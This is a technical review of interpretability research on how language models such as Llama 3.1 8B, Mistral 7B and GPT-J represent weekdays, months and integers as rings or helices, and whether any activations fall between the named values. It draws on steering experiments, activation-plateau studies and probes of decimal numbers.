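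The paper's main measurement is the length of the spline's path through the space of outputs. For ages, this is 8.13 in Hellinger distance, compared with 1.09 for GAGA and 0.54 for the straight line. The paper concludes that the spline overshoots the natural range of outputs, because no two outputs can be more than 1 apart. But that maximum doesn't limit the length of a path that passes through many outputs. The paths cover about 31 years on average, so the spline's length is roughly 0.26 per year of age, while the most direct path between two outputs with nothing in common would have a length of 1.11. A length of 8.13 is therefore expected for a path along which 95% of the intermediate ages become the top answer in turn.

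The activations in these plots also come only from questions with one correct answer. For weekdays, that answer is always a particular day, so gaps between the seven groups would be unsurprising even if other kinds of text produced activations between them.

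## Why does the output change in steps when steering starts at an early layer?

When Gupta and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B around the weekday ring at layer 2, its output changed little near each day and quickly between days, so one lap of the ring produced seven steps. This is probably because each later layer slightly shrinks differences near a day and stretches differences between days, and these effects multiply over about 26 layers. The steps are good evidence that the model sorts positions on the ring into seven days, but weaker evidence that natural activations never fall on the arcs between days. The second conclusion relies on earlier research into activation plateaus, which are regions where small changes to an activation have little effect on later computation.

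### Plateaus around real activations

In *Interim research report: Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took GPT-2 small's early-layer activations on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated each one in a random direction, keeping its length fixed. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from randomly generated activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the output began to change immediately.

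A theory about superposition predicted these steps. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature adds a little unwanted signal to the others, and the network needs some way to suppress small signals. A random nudge adds only a little to each of thousands of features, so the same mechanism would remove it. Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, also warned that there might be a trivial explanation, since the result mostly shows that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it doesn't normally produce.

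Another of their results has held up less well. Moving towards a second real activation seemed to break the plateau sooner than moving in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline for such comparisons, and Heimersheim then added a note to the original report saying that the baseline might explain much of the difference.

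Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues moved activations just after the first layer in a straight line from one real activation to another, and measured how far the last layer's activation moved (*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, 2024). For a pair of prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in", the last layer's activation hardly moved at first, jumped partway along, and then hardly moved again. For another pair, which ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved at a nearly constant rate. It also moved at a nearly constant rate in untrained models, and the jumps became sharper with training and with model size. They saw similar behaviour in several other model families, with Gemma as an exception.

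"On Monday" and "On Tuesday" resemble the mist and dust pair more than the other pair. Janiak and colleagues interpret a straight curve as a sign that both prompts lie in one stable region, so the response between neighbouring days could well have been smooth. However, they found that the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in larger models, perhaps because those models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

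In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) examined how these jumps arise in GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them, and the number of layers between intervention and measurement mattered most. Holding the attention outputs constant along the path, by replacing them with their average, changed little, but doing the same to the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely.

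### Why low sensitivity suggests a natural activation

Training adjusts a network only on activations that occur, so it can directly reward robustness only near those activations. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in image classifiers, whose sensitivity after training varied drastically with distance from the training data.

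*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) provides a harder test for language models than random activations. The researchers built fake activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. In the most careful version, the angles between the directions were similar to those in a real activation. When the researchers moved a real activation towards one of these fakes, the sharpest change came after 43 steps on average, compared with 41 for a real target and 52 for a random one. By that measure, the fakes behaved much like real activations. But when the researchers started from the fakes, they found weaker plateaus than around real activations.

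Plateaus can therefore reveal differences that other tests largely miss. But these experiments compare groups of activations, and a difference between groups doesn't guarantee that sensitivity can classify a single point on a curve.

### Seven steps and seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues steered at the day's name in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and took measurements at the full stop. They avoided questions about weekdays because a prompt that can only be answered with a day might itself force the model into seven states. After these full stops, the model gave weekday names 2.1% of the next-token probability, compared with 73.9% in the arithmetic questions.

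They moved the layer-2 activation around the fitted curve at constant speed. Both the output probabilities and the activation at layer 28 changed slowly near the days and quickly on the arcs. To measure this at single points, they used the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of every possible small change. If $x$ is the steered activation at layer 2 and $h_{28}$ is the activation at the full stop after layer 28, then

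$$J = \frac{\partial h_{28}}{\partial x}, \qquad \delta h_{28} \approx J\,\delta x$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, $J$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the late activation changes with one number in the early activation. Two summaries of it matter here:

$$\text{gain along the ring} = \lVert J\hat t\,\rVert, \qquad \lVert J\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2}$$

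Here $\hat t$ is a unit vector along the fitted curve. A gain of 2 means that a tiny step along the curve moves the late activation twice as far as the step. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert J\rVert_F$, combines the gains in all 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, weighting them equally.

Gupta and colleagues also measured points inside and outside the ring. If $\mu$ is the centre of the ring and $\sigma(u)$ is a point on the curve, they used

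$$p(u,r) = \mu + r\,(\sigma(u)-\mu)$$

at 56 positions around the ring and 17 values of $r$ from 0 to 1.6. On the map of the Frobenius norm, the low-sensitivity region at each day extended outwards past the ring, with higher sensitivity on either side. The result looked like seven spokes of a wheel, so the dips at the days don't depend on staying exactly on the spline.

### Along the ring and in other directions

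The table compares sensitivity between the days with sensitivity at the days. A value of 1 means no difference.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 | 3.56 |
| Gain towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Gain in a random direction perpendicular to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
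| Frobenius norm | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.22 |

The effect is large along the ring in Llama and Mistral and modest in GPT-2 XL. In every other direction, it is much smaller in Llama and Mistral and disappears in GPT-2 XL.

The steps are gradual even when the ratio is large. If the gain rises and falls as a smooth wave between one day and the next, a ratio of 3.71 means that the middle half of each arc produces about 68% of the late activation's movement, compared with 50% for a perfectly even response. Under the same assumption, the middle half would produce about 74% in Mistral and 55% in GPT-2 XL.

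The gain along the ring measures the same steps at a smaller scale, so it isn't independent evidence for them. The late activation has to move from its Monday position to its Tuesday position somewhere along the arc, so if it hardly moves near the two days, it must move faster between them. Any network that distinguishes Monday from Tuesday will have a boundary like this somewhere, whether or not natural inputs land near it.

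The Frobenius norm is more relevant to whether the arcs are natural, because robustness to noise should hold in many directions. The ring's own direction contributes almost nothing to it. If all 4,096 directions had the same gain at a day and only the gain along the ring rose by a factor of 3.71, the norm would rise by less than 0.2%. Llama's 12% difference must therefore involve many directions, or a few very sensitive ones, which suggests that there is more to the arcs than a boundary between two answers. But 12% is small, and hard to interpret without knowing how much the norm rises at activations that are definitely unnatural, such as random ones. GPT-2 XL's 1% difference is almost no evidence that its arcs are off-manifold.

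### Removing the names of the days

The steps might reflect only the model's vocabulary, which has names for seven days and none for the points between them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues set the scores of 14 weekday tokens (each day with and without a leading space) to minus infinity before computing the output probabilities. This made the changes in output much smaller, but the seven peaks remained.

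The scores of individual tokens support the same conclusion. The change in each day name's score peaked once per lap, near its own day. The tokens whose scores changed most regularly, seven times per lap, were unrelated to weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the day names than the vectors of randomly chosen tokens were. Random sets of 14 tokens also showed the sevenfold pattern.

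The steps therefore aren't caused only by the day names in the output. But even when the output contains no day names, the model may settle into representing a single day partway through its layers. Any later prediction that depends on the day can then change in steps, including predictions of words unrelated to the calendar.

### From 26 layers to three

The sevenfold contrast was already developing inside the network. Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 and measured the response at every layer from 3 to 31, and the difference between days and arcs grew with depth. This matches what Shinkle and Heimersheim found in GPT-2 Large.

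A simple model shows how little each layer needs to contribute. Let $t$ be a position between Monday at 0 and Tuesday at 1, and suppose that each layer changes it to

$$t' = t - \frac{a}{2\pi}\sin 2\pi t$$

A small difference near either day shrinks by a factor of $1-a$, and one at the midpoint grows by a factor of $1+a$. After $n$ layers, the ratio between the two gains is

$$\left(\frac{1+a}{1-a}\right)^n$$

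With $a = 0.025$, chosen to match Llama's result, the ratio over 26 layers is 3.67, and a point that starts a quarter of the way to Tuesday ends about 15% of the way there. Over three layers the ratio is only 1.16, which would be hard to see in a plot of the output.

This reconciles the steps with the smooth response that Wurgaft and colleagues found at layer 28, where only a few layers remain. Gupta and colleagues reproduced both results on the same arithmetic questions. Steering at the day's name at layer 2 changed the output in steps, and steering at the answer position at layer 28 changed it smoothly.

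The two interventions also act on different weekday rings, one for the day in the question and one for the answer. Steering the day's name produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but 0% by layer 22. Steering the answer position had no effect until layer 18 and worked 83% of the time by layer 31.

Feucht and colleagues studied what happens between these two sites and found that Llama 3.1 8B answers such questions by ordinary addition, mostly in the MLP at layer 18. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. They couldn't reliably find a ring at the answer position until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its two inputs. So the model builds the late ring from the sum rather than carrying the early ring forward.

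Early and late steering act on different represented variables as well as leaving different numbers of layers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of remaining layers. But the conversion to a number and back can't be the only cause of the steps, because they also appear in the sentences about trains, which require no addition.

### A low-sensitivity route off the spline

The spline might take the wrong route, since the seven centroids aren't enough to rule out a path through other dimensions. In that case, high sensitivity on the fitted arc wouldn't be evidence about the model's own path. Gupta and colleagues reply that they deliberately used the same construction as Wurgaft and colleagues, and that a fitted curve that misses the real one is a problem for anyone who uses it to interpret or steer the model.

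That is a fair answer to people who use the spline, but it doesn't show whether the model has any intermediate states. The map of spokes doesn't show this either, because it covers only one surface, made by stretching and shrinking the fitted curve, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

If a real path exists elsewhere, there should be a route between the two days along which the Frobenius norm stays as low as it is at the centroids. The gain along that route couldn't fall to zero, because the late activation still has to get from one day to the other, but it could be nearly constant. Searching for such a route would test this. Failing to find one would be evidence against the path, and the more thorough the search, the stronger that evidence would be.

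### Other causes of a plateau

Low sensitivity may also be an unreliable sign that an activation is natural. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how strongly their result supports seven discrete states. One reason for caution is that the low-sensitivity spokes on their map continue past the ring to points beyond every centroid.

The most recent work on plateaus adds another reason. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed activations in two meaningful directions, such as wealth and gender, and in mixtures of the two. Let $x$ and $y$ be the sizes of the push in each direction when the plateau breaks, with each measured relative to the size that breaks it alone. They fitted

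$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

If $p$ is 2, a mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau at the same overall size as either direction alone. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to be larger. In Gemma 2 9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions obtained by contrasting pairs of prompts and 2.02 for random directions. At 2.30, an equal mixture has to be about 5% larger than either direction alone. The contrastive directions gave values above 2 in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The edge of a plateau therefore depends on which features change as well as how far the activation moves.

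Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could have causes other than error correction. A network might learn a more general kind of robustness, or its natural activations might lie on a manifold, with later layers mapping small departures back onto it. If the whole ring of weekdays were such a manifold, later layers would suppress movements off the ring and preserve movements along it, so the gain along the ring would be about the same at Monday as halfway to Tuesday. In Llama and Mistral, that gain varies far more than any other. This fits seven separate points that attract nearby activations better than it fits a continuous ring. GPT-2 XL, with a ratio of 1.34, is closer to what we would expect from a continuous ring.

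The smaller differences in the Frobenius norm could come from rescaling. Transformer layers rescale each activation to a standard length before using it, so a change of fixed size has more effect on a short activation than on a long one. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that activations did get shorter near plateau boundaries. If activations were 11% shorter between the days, sensitivity would rise by about 12% in every direction, which is the size of Llama's overall effect. This wouldn't explain the factor of 3.71 along the ring. Plateaus in general don't require rescaling either, since they persisted in a version of GPT-2 Large without it. Comparing activation lengths at the days and on the arcs would show how much rescaling matters here.

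### Rounding a continuous quantity

The output can also change in steps when the underlying variable is continuous. Layer 2 could represent a continuous time of the week, which later layers round to the nearest day because the rest of the sentence depends only on the day.

Gupta and colleagues partly address this by using sentences that don't require the model to output a weekday. But the model's predictions after "On Monday, she missed her train." might still depend only on which day it was, so rounding could be useful there too. The growth of the contrast across layers doesn't distinguish rounding from correction towards seven discrete states, because the two would look the same if they happened gradually.

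Other inputs and tasks could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model rounds a continuous quantity, natural inputs should produce activations along the arcs at layer 2, and a task that needs the finer value should respond more smoothly to steering. If the model has only seven states, changing the task shouldn't reveal anything between them. Gupta and colleagues tried one task that needs a finer value, predicting an hour, and found that steering partway towards the next day barely changed the hour. Repeating the measurements on a variable that really is continuous would also show whether later layers create steps there. They suggest colour for future work.

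## Do any real inputs produce activations between the weekdays?

A few do, such as the word "weekend", which in Mistral 7B produces activations between those for Saturday and Sunday. But researchers have not found that clock times, uncertainty about the day or ordinary web text systematically fill the arcs between weekdays. Clock times mostly move activations out of the plane of the ring, while uncertainty mostly moves them towards the ring's centre. The evidence is strongest for clock times and weakest for uncertainty between neighbouring days, the kind an arc would be best suited to represent.

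### Searching for features with more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues found the circles using sparse autoencoders, without searching specifically for calendar features. They argued that if a feature needs two dimensions, the autoencoder should learn many similar directions that cover it, because it can then reconstruct each activation from very few of them. They therefore grouped directions by similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

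This gave 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small and about 2,700 in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. The researchers inspected roughly 500 of the GPT-2 groups and 2,000 of the Mistral groups, and found rings of days and months in both models.

To test whether models use these rings, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 correctly and Llama 29. At the token for the starting day, they trained a linear probe to turn the activation's first five principal components into a point on a circle:

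$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right), \qquad \alpha = 0, \dots, 6$$

They then moved the activation to another day's point on this circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about that day. The two circle coordinates therefore carried most of the information about the starting day that the model used.

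That experiment used only the positions of the seven days. Another experiment, at layer 5 of Mistral, used 100 angles and distances from the centre of up to twice the radius, and recorded which day became the top answer. The answer depended mainly on the angle. But a map of top answers assigns every point to one of the seven days, so it can't show whether a point between two days means anything else.

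### Early and late in the day

The days and months in these plots clustered at the corners of a polygon. Engels and colleagues wrote that "there is nothing 'between' adjacent weekdays or months along the circle". To look for intermediate points, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and a second set with "morning" and "evening". They projected the activations from layer 30, near the end of the model, onto the top two principal components of the plain day names. The early phrases fell towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next, as they would if the ring represented continuous time.

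The activations move in the expected directions, but the experiment had no comparison phrases, so other modifiers might have moved them just as far. The plot also shows only movement within the weekday plane, so it would look the same if the time of day moved activations much farther in some other direction.

### "Weekend" and "winter"

The same search found clearer examples of inputs whose activations fall between the samples. In Mistral's layer 8, Engels and colleagues saw that activations for "weekend" fell between those for Saturday and Sunday. The names of seasons fell among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

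These words occupy gaps between days, but they don't name intermediate times. "Weekend" covers both Saturday and Sunday, and it may lie between them because it has much in common with both. A monitoring tool that read positions on the curve as times could report it as late Saturday night.

It is also unclear whether "weekend" lies on the arc between Saturday and Sunday. An exact average of the two days would lie slightly inside the ring, and the plots show only two dimensions of activations rebuilt from one group of directions. Nobody has steered a model to the "weekend" position to see how the effect differs from steering to Saturday or Sunday.

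### Clock times mostly leave the plane

Gupta and colleagues tested the time-of-day interpretation in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences like "It was [time] on Monday," each naming one of 22 clock hours and then a day. They read the activation at the day's name, where the model could already have used the time because it came earlier in the sentence.

Differences between hours accounted for 99% of the variance in the first principal component of these activations. The second and third components mostly reflected the day and contained the weekday ring. When the activations were averaged by hour, 99.8% of the variance among those averages lay outside the weekday plane. Because variance grows with the square of distance, the typical movement within the plane was less than a twentieth of the total. The plots from Mistral could show only this kind of small component.

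Within the plane, early hours moved activations towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as in Mistral, but the largest shift was 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, so a midnight halfway between them should have produced a shift of 22 to 30 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size to the clock times. A shift of a few degrees therefore isn't a reliable sign of time, although the unrelated phrases don't explain why the clock times moved activations in the expected directions.

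A steering experiment then tested whether the model uses these shifts. Gupta and colleagues used 84 prompts that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities for 625 ways of writing a time, including "7pm" and "19:00", to get a probability $p_h$ for each hour $h$. They then took the average around a 24-hour clock face:

$$\bar h = \frac{24}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}\left(\sum_h p_h\sin\tfrac{2\pi h}{24},\ \sum_h p_h\cos\tfrac{2\pi h}{24}\right)$$

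With this formula, the average of 11 pm and 1 am is midnight instead of noon.

At each layer from 2 to 28, they moved the activation at the day's name 15%, 30% or 50% of the way to the next or previous day. Even the 50% move changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02, or about a minute. If one step around the ring corresponded to 24 hours, the 30% move would have changed it by about seven hours.

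The comparison direction was the average difference between activations for late and early times, with the part along the ring removed. Moving the activation the same distance in this direction shifted the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Moving it in a random direction shifted the prediction by less than 0.03 hours.

The off-ring result rules out the objection that the prompts were too insensitive to detect a change in the time of day. Llama represents the time in a form that affects its predictions, but almost none of that effect comes from position on the weekday ring. The small shifts along the ring might still affect other predictions, since the experiment tested only the hour.

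### Doubt about the day

The arcs might represent uncertainty instead of time. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that ranged from "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" to the reverse. They combined five levels of confidence with all 21 pairs of days, both orders of the days in each pair, and 32 sentence endings, which gave 6,720 prompts. They read the layer 28 output at the full stop.

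They described each activation by its direction from the centre of the ring and its distance from it. Let $z$ be the activation projected into the weekday subspace, $\mu$ the centre and $\sigma(u)$ a point on the fitted curve. The line from $\mu$ through $\sigma(u)$ is called a spoke. They chose the coordinate $u$ whose spoke pointed most nearly towards $z$, and then computed

$$r = \frac{(z-\mu)\cdot\hat s(u)}{\lVert\sigma(u)-\mu\rVert}, \qquad w = \frac{u-u_A}{u_B-u_A}$$

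where $\hat s(u)$ is a unit vector along the spoke, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the coordinates of the two named days. The radius $r$ is 0 at the centre and 1 on the ring, and $w$ goes from 0 at the first day to 1 at the second. If doubt moved activations along the ring, $w$ would change gradually while $r$ stayed about the same.

Activations mostly stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards as the odds became more even. Their average radius was 21% to 27% smaller at even odds than when one day was stated as certain. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43. When the other day became more likely, 76% to 95% of activations lay along that day's spoke, and they moved outwards again as the stated confidence grew.

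These numbers also don't fit a plain average of the two days. On a regular ring, the average of two days has a radius 38% smaller than the ring's if the days are two apart, and 78% smaller if they are three apart. An average would also point halfway between the two days, but these activations stayed closer to one of them.

Five other sets of wording, including percentages and odds such as "nine in ten", gave the same pattern. Activations were closer to the centre with numerical wording than with verbal wording. The radius therefore depends on phrasing as well as on doubt, which makes it a poor direct measure of the model's uncertainty.

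### Why neighbouring days are the hard case

The results are clearest for pairs two or three days apart, but those pairs are weak evidence about what the arcs represent. The point on the ring halfway between Monday and Wednesday is Tuesday, so a model that represented "either Monday or Wednesday" there would confuse it with Tuesday, whatever the arcs mean. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday isn't another day, so using the arc to represent uncertainty would make the most sense for adjacent days.

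For neighbouring days, however, the two groups of activations don't separate cleanly. At a radius of 0.43, neighbouring spokes are only about 0.37 ring radii apart. Suppose activations scatter around each spoke by 0.23 ring radii, as they do in web text after a correction for context. That is about 0.16 in any one direction, so the groups' centres are 2.3 standard deviations apart. Two equal bell-shaped groups merge into a single hump at a separation of 2 standard deviations, so even two distinct states would leave barely any gap. For days two apart, the separation is about 4.1 standard deviations, and the gap is easy to see.

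The results for neighbouring days could therefore come from two overlapping groups or from some true intermediate activations. Measuring the activations in more dimensions, or at a position where the ring is larger, might distinguish these possibilities.

### When an average looks like a midpoint

Averaging can make it look as if there are intermediate activations when there are none. Suppose that, among sentences split evenly between Monday and Thursday, half produce activations near Monday's centroid and half near Thursday's. The average lies midway along the chord, although no activation is near it. As the sentences favour Thursday more strongly, more of the activations fall near Thursday, so a plot of the averages shows a continuous path between the two days even though every activation is close to one of them. Gupta and colleagues avoided this where they could by separating the two groups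 of activations before averaging.

The same problem affects the nested rings that Wurgaft and colleagues found in layer 70 of Llama 3.1 70B. They divided the weekday questions into four groups by the number added (1 to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 15 and 16 to 20). Each group's seven averages formed a ring, and the rings together formed a curved cylinder. When they steered around each of the first three rings, the answers passed through the days in order, and the probabilities were more spread out on the rings for larger numbers.

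This agrees with the pattern for stated doubt, since certainty changes across the rings and not along any one of them. However, if harder sums sometimes put an activation near a neighbouring day, the averages would form a smaller ring even if every individual activation stayed at full radius. If 40% of activations were displaced, half to each neighbour, the average would be at about 0.85 of the full radius. Such displacement wouldn't explain why the rings also separate into a cylinder, but the cylinder might partly represent the size of the number added, which changes along with the uncertainty.

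### Nearly fifty thousand excerpts

Prompts written by researchers can test only the meanings they think of. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large dataset of web text. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended with the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane at layer 28 and kept the other 32,799 for the test.

At first, the gaps between weekdays seemed to be full of activations. Activations for the same day scattered around their average by 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were about 0.90 ring radii apart. If the scatter is bell-shaped and equal in every direction, roughly a third of the activations lie more than halfway towards a neighbouring day's position. Reading the day from raw coordinates in this plane would often give the wrong answer.

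Most of this scatter came from the preceding text shifting the activations for all seven days together. To measure this shift, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, ran all seven versions, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23, so the shared shift accounted for about 87% of the squared scatter. After the subtraction, the activations formed seven clusters, one for each day.

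Subtracting the average doesn't remove movement around the ring. If a phrase such as "late on" turned all seven activations by the same angle, their average would still be at the centre of the ring, so the turn would remain after subtraction. The clusters would then have stretched along the arcs, but they mostly didn't.

Steering leaves open the possibility that the model's own route between two days runs through dimensions the fitted curve misses. The result helps here too, because a continuous path of activations from Monday to Tuesday would stay continuous when projected onto the weekday plane, so it would have to cross the space between the clusters somewhere. There is no sign of such a path in the web text for common contexts.

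A few unusual phrases could produce truly intermediate activations without noticeably changing the overall distribution. With a scatter of 0.23, chance alone would put about one activation in 200 at least halfway to a neighbouring day, so finding these phrases would require reading the individual excerpts.

### What the web text could have missed

The excerpts all ended in a day's name, so the sample left out "weekend", the only word known to land between two days in Mistral. It also missed most mentions of the time of day, which English usually puts after the day, as in "Monday night". A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "Monday" can't depend on "night". Using activations from later tokens wouldn't easily solve this, because in the same excerpts the ring shrank to about a tenth of its size at the tokens after the day's name.

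The choice of layer may matter more. The researchers looked at layer 28, but steering from layer 2 produced steps, so the model might have moved any intermediate activations at layer 2 towards the nearest day by layer 28. The clock-time steering covered layers 2 to 28, so it provides better evidence about the early ring, but only for time. Repeating the web-text test at layer 2 would check for intermediate weekday activations there.

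All three tests used Llama 3.1 8B and one concept. They make it unlikely that the arcs in this model represent time of day, and they show that common contexts don't produce activations along the arcs at a late layer. They don't rule out rarer meanings, early-layer positions that disappear later, or different behaviour in other models.

### Dates between the months

Months would make a good second case, because dates such as 31 January give many natural values between one month and the next. But nobody appears to have published a test of whether the activations for dates lie along the arcs between months on a language model's month ring. The closest results show that dates can form a ring of their own.

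Modell and colleagues found a loop for the 365 calendar dates in a separate OpenAI embedding model, which gives one vector for a whole text. Their analysis didn't include the names of the months by themselves, so it doesn't show whether 31 January lies between the points for "January" and "February".

Tiblias and colleagues studied several language models' activations on sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January." When the task was to identify who had taken a bus first, a circle fit the dates best in most models. When the task was to identify who was born in a particular season, the same range of dates formed separate clusters. Whether a model has activations between two groups of dates can therefore depend on the task.

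A good circular fit doesn't show that the dates fill the gaps between months, either. The researchers scored their supervised projection on how well the distances between held-out dates matched those on a circle, with higher scores for a closer match. Twelve tight clusters on a perfect circle, one for each month, would score about 4.5 even if the activations contained no information about the day of the month. Three models without instruction tuning scored lower, between 2.1 and 3.1.

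A direct test would put month names and dates into the same sentence templates, fit a curve through the twelve month centroids alone, and measure where the dates fall. If the dates fall between the months, late January should lie closer to February than early January does, by much more than an unrelated modifier would cause. Steering along the curve should also change predictions that depend on the date within the month, such as how many days remain until February.

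## Does anything lie between the integers?

There is no good evidence that language models place fractions on the curves researchers fit through whole-number activations. Models usually read "3.5" as several tokens, and the experiments on these curves use only whole numbers. Whether a halfway point means anything seems to depend on the task. Comparing two numbers relies largely on position along one direction, where a point between 3 and 4 has an obvious meaning. Addition, however, relies on waves tied to the decimal digits, and the wave that separates odd from even has no useful value at 3.5.

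### What the fitted helix gives at 3.5

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix, a line combined with four waves, to the activations for 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The first principal component rises steadily over that range and then jumps at 100. Each number up to 361 is a single token in GPT-J, so the jump can't come from splitting longer numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. A curve through 99 and 100 would have to cross this jump, so the arc between them has even less support than the arcs between other neighboring integers.

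To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on an addition problem and then on a second problem with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the activation at the first number with the helix's point for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the real activation. Replacing the helix with nine principal components gave 6.13, and replacing it with a ninth-degree polynomial gave 3.09. The polynomial is a smooth curve without waves, and it reproduced less than half of the real activation's effect. The researchers inserted only points that stood for whole numbers, so the experiment did not test the points between them.

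The formula also returns a point for 3.5. The table compares it with the points for 3 and 4, giving positions on the circles as angles.

| Part of the helix | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Circle with period 100 | 10.8° | 12.6° | 14.4° |
| Circle with period 10 | 108° | 126° | 144° |
| Circle with period 5 | 216° | 252° | 288° |
| Period-2 cosine | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The value 3.5 has a natural interpretation on the line. The period-2 cosine represents parity: it is −1 at odd numbers, 1 at even numbers, and zero at 3.5. Zero is correct in a sense, since 3.5 is neither odd nor even, but averaging the cosine values of an odd and an even number also gives zero. The matching sine would distinguish the two cases, but data from whole numbers can't determine how a network would represent it, because the sine is zero at every whole number.

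The average of the helix's points for 3 and 4 is close to its point for 3.5. The average has the same position on the line and the same parity as the point for 3.5, but it is 5% closer to the centre of the period-10 circle and 19% closer to the centre of the period-5 circle. A vector for "three and a half" would therefore be hard to distinguish from one for "either three or four".

Feucht and colleagues found two neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that write the parity of a sum. When they switched off both, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. This hints that a model missing parity information may respond with something more like uncertainty between whole numbers than a fraction.

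Missing parity could also cause trouble in arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest, but couldn't confirm, that models add using trigonometric identities. For parity the identity is

$$\cos \pi(a+b) = \cos\pi a\,\cos\pi b - \sin\pi a\,\sin\pi b$$

For whole numbers the second product is always zero, so a model doesn't need to compute it to add them. For 3.5 + 3.5, the first product is zero and the answer comes entirely from the second. That answer is −1, which correctly marks 7 as odd. A model that never learned the sine could still get the other circles right but would have no parity signal for this sum.

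Doubling would be a better test than addition of whether a model treats the halfway point as a value. Doubling the point between 3 and 4 would give 7 if the model treats it as 3.5, but 6 or 8 if the model treats it as "either 3 or 4". Adding two halfway points separates these cases less well, because two independent guesses of 3 or 4 would also add up to 7 half the time.

The line alone, without the circles, is too imprecise to represent halves. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations with an $R^2$ of 0.997 and tried to add numbers by adding positions along it. For answers below 100, this method gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Over the numbers from 0 to 99, an $R^2$ of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is about three times the distance from 3 to 3.5.

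### Why "3.5" may be somewhere else entirely

A tokenizer normally splits "3.5" into "3", "." and "5". The activation at "3" can't depend on the tokens after it, so the ".5" can't move it along the helix towards 4.

The full value first becomes available at "5". But the activation there also has to represent the digit 5 and its place after a decimal point, so it might be far from the activations for 3 and 4. The model could also keep the 3 and the 5 as separate pieces without combining them into one quantity. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* decodes long whole numbers piece by piece, using a probe on the last token's activation to recover each piece separately as a value from 0 to 999.

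Probes like this one choose from a list of whole numbers, so they can't return 3.5. The same limit applies to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), where a classifier trained on the input vectors for some numbers identified other numbers from their vectors with very high accuracy. This is good evidence of a regular pattern across the whole numbers, but it doesn't test whether the pattern continues between them.

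Designers can build representations of fractions into a model. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds a special number token whose vector depends on the number's value. But it encodes the integer and fractional parts separately, so it doesn't guarantee that the vector for 3.5 lies halfway between the vectors for 3 and 4.

### The few tests with decimals

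*Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) tested the vectors that earlier language models produced for numbers with one decimal place. The task was to find the largest of five numbers. In half of the lists, all five had the same whole-number part, as in 15.3, 15.6, 15.1, 15.8 and 15.2, so comparing whole numbers wasn't enough. Success would show that the vectors contain the fractional digit, but not that the vector for 15.3 lies between the vectors for 15 and 16.

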